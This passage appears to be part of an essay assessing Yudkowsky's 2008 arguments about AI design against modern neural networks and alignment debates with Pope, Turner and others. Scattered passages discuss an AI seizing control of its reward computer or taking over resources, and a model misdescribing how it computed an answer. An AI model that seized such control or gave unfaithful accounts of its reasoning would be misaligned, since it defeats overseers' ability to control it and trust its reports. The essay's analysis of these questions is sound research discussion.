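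Yudkowsky did not think an answering machine was impossible. In the comments he wrote that the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the idea seriously, so he reconsidered every year or so how much safety it would add. He thought it would not let designers skip any of the theoretical work or "any of the proofs". An AI that could reliably answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would need everything that a Friendly AI needs.

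He concluded that "There is no nontechnical solution to Friendly AI," meaning that no plan would work if its author thought about the AI in terms of everyday causes and imagined minds. His examples make this plausible, but they refute particular plans, several of them careless ones he had met on email lists or in conversation. He also argued more generally that we divide the world into objects and events that suit us, and a superintelligence may divide it differently, much as biologists found that bodies consist of cells. An instruction in our terms might then refer to something unexpected in the AI's terms. This is a reason to distrust informal plans, though it doesn't show how often they would fail or how badly.

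### Yudkowsky's own designs

Yudkowsky had made such plans himself. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length proposal for an AI with safe goals. It warns at length against expecting an AI to be selfish or rebellious because a human in its place would be. Five years later he told Hibbard that he no longer held its ideas, and that critics could fairly quote it as an example of what not to do. He stood by some of its criticisms of other methods, but when Hibbard pressed him, he could not think of a positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a derivation that was already standard. Evidently he had warned others against human analogies for years without knowing what to put in their place.

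In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which describes a mind in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In it, he already attacked semantic networks for treating a symbol as if it were a concept. In his own design, the system would form concepts by finding patterns in its sensory experience, combine those concepts into thoughts, and string thoughts into deliberation.

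The design does well against the lever argument, because Yudkowsky saw that a word needs machinery behind it and tried to say what that machinery does. It does less well against his 2008 advice to investors, which was to ask why a system should work and accept no answer that points to humans. The code level easily meets that standard, and vision researchers could supply real algorithms for parts of the sensory level. But for concepts, he described the job and gave no procedure for doing it. His account of thoughts and deliberation relies on what we know about human thinking. If we renamed the top three levels G1, G2 and G3, we would still know that each builds on the one below, but not what the machine would do in a new situation. He divided the problem in far more detail than someone who draws a box labelled REASONING, but a programmer would still not have known what to write.

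His later proposal for an AI's goals has the same difficulty. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated his account of what Friendliness is. It proposed, roughly, that the AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster. "Want" and "knew more" are still mental terms. He was describing an objective and could reasonably leave the method for later, but nobody could have built the AI from his description.

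Five weeks after "Dreams of AI Design", Yudkowsky described his own error in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). In late 2002 he had realised that the AI designs he proposed in 1997 would have been disastrous, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He had claimed to allow for the risk of a basic mistake and argued for going ahead anyway, but that risk had never felt real to him. He decided to stop and say "I'm not ready", which he found hard because AGI researchers gave credit to people who had code or at least planned to write some.

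Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought someone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and would also finish after the people building the first powerful AGI. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness and AGI design could not be separated, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Legg answered that this made matters worse, since a small group was now attempting a harder problem with fewer of the available methods.

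Legg's first point is difficult to answer if one accepts Yudkowsky's own argument. Someone with no design to study has to imagine the machine, and Yudkowsky had just explained in "Dreams of AI Design" how easily people mistake imagining a machine for knowing how it works.

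## How the argument has held up against neural networks and within AI safety research

Neural networks now do much of what AGI builders could only promise in 2008, and nobody had to write down a theory of intelligence first. Whether this refutes Yudkowsky depends on which of three claims we consider. The mildest is that a network's likeness to the brain is no reason to expect it to think. A bolder claim is that nobody will build strong AI without first reducing intelligence to non-mental parts. The third, about safety, is that nobody can be sure of an AI's goals without such a reduction.

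### What Yudkowsky wrote about networks in 2008

The essay's jibe at "massively parallel" networks supports the mild claim. We have to look at Yudkowsky's posts from later in 2008 to see how far he held the bold one.

In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, from 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky described neural networks and logic programs as two designs among many. He mostly attacked the sales pitch that networks must work because logic programs had failed. He predicted that traditional logic programs would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon, but he made no such prediction about networks. Although he told a commenter that he was "no fan of neurons", he thought a network was easier to analyse because more of its work happens inside the computer and less in the head of the person typing in the symbols.

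Three weeks later, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, recalled talking to a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky told him that not knowing was bad, and that he would have no grounds for expecting such an AI to do anything good. The post lists five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence:

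- run the best neural network algorithms on a computer as fast as the brain
- wait for the internet to become complex enough
- type in a huge number of commonsense facts
- scan a human brain and copy it
- repeat evolution on a vast computer

He conceded that copying a brain and repeating evolution would eventually work. He did not say this of neural networks.

Yudkowsky was not consistent about the bold claim, though. Four days later he wrote that the first AI to improve itself rapidly would by default be an unfriendly one, "built by researchers with shallow insights." So he must have thought that people could build a powerful AI without understanding it deeply, though he considered deep understanding the efficient way and the only safe way. He also expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computing than a human does, whereas today's language models train on far more text than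 anyone could read in a lifetime.

Hanson made a different mistake in the same debate. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, and defended the aims of Cyc, a long-running project to type common sense into a computer. Yudkowsky was much closer to what happened on this point. He thought intelligence was about being able to learn many things, and dismissed Cyc as tape-recording English sentences.

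### What training changed

A network with a single connection shows how training works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight, w, and we want it to turn 2 into 6. We start with w = 1, so the output is 2. We measure the error with a formula called the loss. Here the loss is the square of the difference between the output and the target, which is 16. The slope of the loss shows that raising w will reduce it, and how steeply. If we raise w by a tenth of the slope's size, w becomes 2.6 and the output 5.2. After another step, w is 2.92 and the output 5.84. The weight is approaching 3, although no programmer entered that value.

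A large network has billions of weights or more, and backpropagation finds the slope of the loss for each one by working backwards from the output. Yudkowsky explained this method clearly in 2008. The designers choose the loss and the rule for changing the weights, and can state both exactly, but they don't choose what the weights will come to represent. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, compares the training code to a genome and the weights to the connections that a brain forms during a lifetime.

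A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. It stores "apple" as a list of numbers, which are random at first. Training adjusts them until they help with prediction, so they end up more like the numbers for "pear" than those for "Tuesday". If we replaced "apple" with G1 throughout the training text, the model would learn much the same numbers for G1 and would still suggest it as a pie filling. The English word hardly matters here, whereas in the semantic network it made a nearly empty symbol look meaningful. Training has built some of the machinery that the symbol lacked. Text-only training includes no images of apples, but developers now train the leading models on pictures too, and these models can find an apple in a photograph.

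Such systems can now do a good deal of professional work. Even in 2023, as Pope noted, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could beat most people on a variety of difficult exams, though it could not reliably count the words in a sentence.

### Whether the brain was a good clue

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, counted Yudkowsky among the experts who had wrongly doubted neural networks. He cited a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky ridicules a builder for saying that his network is "highly parallel", like the brain. A reader replied that Yudkowsky had only said that a machine does not gain the brain's intelligence by sharing one of its features. The reader added that a network's arrangement matters a great deal, so a builder whose whole plan was to make it wide would have failed. Pope answered that people who became optimistic about networks because of the brain had still been right.

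The reader's point about logic is correct, but it does not refute Pope's answer, because a resemblance can be evidence without being proof. The brain shows that a network of fairly simple units, adjusted by experience, can think, and this should have raised anyone's estimate that an artificial one could. It does not show which units to use or how to connect them, and for decades most attempts achieved little. Yudkowsky was right that the comparison could not replace a design, but he gave it too little weight as a reason to keep looking for one.

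Pope also noted that brains and leading AI systems both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of learning from reward. AI researchers were generally looking for whatever worked on language, not trying to copy the brain. The resemblance is therefore a result rather than a design goal, which is what Jaynes wanted of any resemblance between his robot and human reasoning. Because it emerged only after the systems were built, it could not have given an investor in 2008 a reason for confidence.

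### Building without understanding

In "Artificial Addition", a 2007 parable, Yudkowsky imagined people who cannot do arithmetic trying to build a machine that can. One of them proposes training a neural network to do sums without anyone understanding how it does them. Yudkowsky meant this proposal to sound foolish, but language models trained this way now routinely do sums.

On a LessWrong rerun of the December 2008 post, a reader objected that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that outperformed other methods even though people did not understand them. Another reader later answered Yudkowsky's comparison with flight by citing the Montgolfier brothers, who built a working hot-air balloon while mistakenly believing that smoke lifted it. They could still build a balloon, watch what it did and try again.

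AI engineers had more knowledge to work from than the Montgolfiers. They knew exactly how a network learns, which is a real reduction of a mental word, and they found by experiment which designs improved with more data and computing. They had no comparable account of what a trained network knows or how it reasons, but contrary to the bold claim, they did not need one. Yudkowsky might have avoided the mistake by listing training alongside evolution, since both use large amounts of resources to produce working designs without understanding them.

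Yudkowsky's defenders say he was mainly wrong about the timing. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, but objected that they would be too hard to understand and make safe. According to Branwen, almost everyone on LessWrong thought in 2008 that powerful networks were a very long way off, because the best that networks could do then was win contests at reading handwritten digits. He made a partial exception for Shane Legg, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, partly because of faster computers and partly because of discoveries about the brain that turned out to matter little.

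This account of the period is fair, but it makes Yudkowsky sound more neutral than he was. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, collected Yudkowsky's remarks from those years and argued that nobody who expected networks to work would have written them. Turner's reading fits the tone of the posts better. Another defender suggested that Yudkowsky might have believed in networks but kept quiet because he thought them dangerous, but we can't credit him with a prediction he didn't make.

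In 2022, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel complained more broadly that Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. Garfinkel described his own examples as cherry-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate how often Yudkowsky was wrong.

Yudkowsky has admitted that he was partly wrong. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected this technology to become through scaling. In a talk that year he guessed that AI would surpass humanity after at most two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind language models. He no longer thought that people had to understand intelligence before they could build it.

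### Whether anyone can be sure of a network's goals

In "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that engineers understand the process that produces an AI but not the resulting AI, and so have no reliable way to give it the goals they want. In 2008 Yudkowsky had treated this lack of understanding as a mistake in how people tried to build AI, and by 2025 it was part of his case that AI is dangerous. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, complained that the book offers vague theory and long parables where readers would expect evidence.

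*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives some evidence of how much engineers understand about the neural networks they build. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace the steps that led to particular answers. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only part of what the model had done.

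One of their successes was explaining how the model adds 36 and 59. It estimated the rough size of the answer along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two. When the researchers asked it how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Anyone who had predicted the method by imagining how they would do the sum, or by asking the model, would have been wrong.

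Researchers can therefore find a real mechanism inside a network after training, which the 2008 posts gave little reason to expect. But addition is an easy case, because we know the right answer and several ways to compute it. Nobody has a comparable description of how a good goal would appear in a network's weights. If being sure that a network is safe requires that kind of inspection, Yudkowsky's claim about safety is still correct on this evidence.

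Pope thinks we can get reasonable confidence without it. His argument relies on one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, in which evolution shaped people to want foods like honey and gazelle, and we ended up wanting ice cream. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that training for one thing can produce a desire for another. In Pope's account, evolution built circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. When a person eats ice cream, the circuits respond, and the person becomes more likely to seek it out again. The person learned to like ice cream by being rewarded for eating it, so Pope concludes that engineers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions.

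This is the sort of explanation "Dreams of AI Design" asked for, since every step names a cause and none depends on imagining what evolution wanted. It shows that the ice cream example is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky supposed. As Pope acknowledges, the engineering is still not easy, because the reward often comes from another trained network whose exact behaviour its makers don't know, so they may reward a bad action without noticing.

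The two also disagree about how much confidence is enough. Pope considers a technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time very close to a full solution, while Yudkowsky fears that a single failure could be fatal. Pope points out that parents raise children to have good values without proof that it will work. Yudkowsky had answered in 2008 that children evolved to respond to their parents. Pope replies that training works directly on an AI's weights and mostly uses text written by people, so it has an influence on the AI that evolution never had on us. If he is right, testing and better training data can do a lot, though they still would not provide the guarantee Yudkowsky was asking for.

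### The same charge against safety researchers

In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) accused AI safety researchers of the mistake that Yudkowsky's essay warned against. He quoted McDermott on wishful names and listed words that he thought were misleading his own field, among them "reward", "optimizer", "agent" and "power-seeking". He wrote that he and others had made the mistake even after reading the essay, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to word games.

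"Reward" is his clearest example. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various actions and a formula scores the results. The training code uses the score to change the network's weights so that high-scoring actions become more common, but the network need not contain any representation of the score. Because people want rewards, the word makes it seem obvious that a trained AI will want reward too, and might seize control of the computer that assigns it. If we call the score the "update signal", this no longer seems obvious. A network might still learn to pursue its score, but somebody would have to argue for that.

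Turner also wrote that much of the case for expecting accidents with advanced AI came down to "a set of subtle word games." Many commenters rejected this larger claim, though they agreed with his criticism of the terms. One reader took a well-known argument that training could lead an AI to seize power, replaced "reward" with a phrase for whatever had led to reinforcement, and thought the argument still held. Turner disagreed, saying that without the word it was harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals for the AI. He also said he had not written the essay to support the larger claim, and the essay does not analyze any argument for AI risk in enough detail to do so.

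Another reader objected that many people use these words in their technical sense and are not confused. When he says "expectation" he means a weighted average, and he did not want to prove this each time. He suggested judging arguments and leaving vocabulary alone until somebody reasons badly with it. Turner answered that this was roughly what he did. He had talked to people and found mistakes that matched the connotations of their words before deciding they were confused. He worried most about new researchers, who pick up the words before they know the mathematics. That seems likely, though his evidence is his own experience and conversations, which other people cannot check.

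Turner's remedy was to think in longer, more exact phrases. One of his replacements for "optimal" was "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations". Readers found such phrases hard to keep in mind, and one warned that they could make us feel we understand words like "belief" when we don't.

A more practical suggestion was to ask for a typical example and follow the argument through it. Someone who says that a powerful optimizer will want to take over the world might describe an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and could make more by taking over more resources. We can then ask whether anyone would train an AI in a way that gave it this goal, or whether a system like today's would "want" shoes in the required sense. Asking for an example works better than asking for a definition because people often use a word sensibly without being able to define it. It also shows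 where an argument depends on an assumption that its author hadn't noticed.

### Whether a language model "thinks"

Human-like terms have also spread far beyond safety research. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that these terms were common in work on language models and becoming more common. They agreed that the terms are often useful, but argued that the assumptions behind them can limit what researchers try.

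Human-like terms are easier to justify now than in 2008. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so imagining a person is often a good way to predict what a model will write next. This is much less reliable for predicting how the model arrives at its answer, as the addition example showed.

Many recent models write out a long passage of working, which their makers call "thinking" or "reasoning", before they answer. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the content of such passages matters. They trained small networks to solve mazes, using examples in which a record of a search through the maze came before the solution. They trained others on examples where the record had nothing to do with the maze it accompanied. These networks solved mazes about as well as the first, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The solution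 did not depend on the record in these networks, although a reader who saw a sensible-looking record followed by a correct solution would naturally have assumed that one led to the other. Commercial language models are far larger and learn from ordinary language, so their working may do more than these records did.
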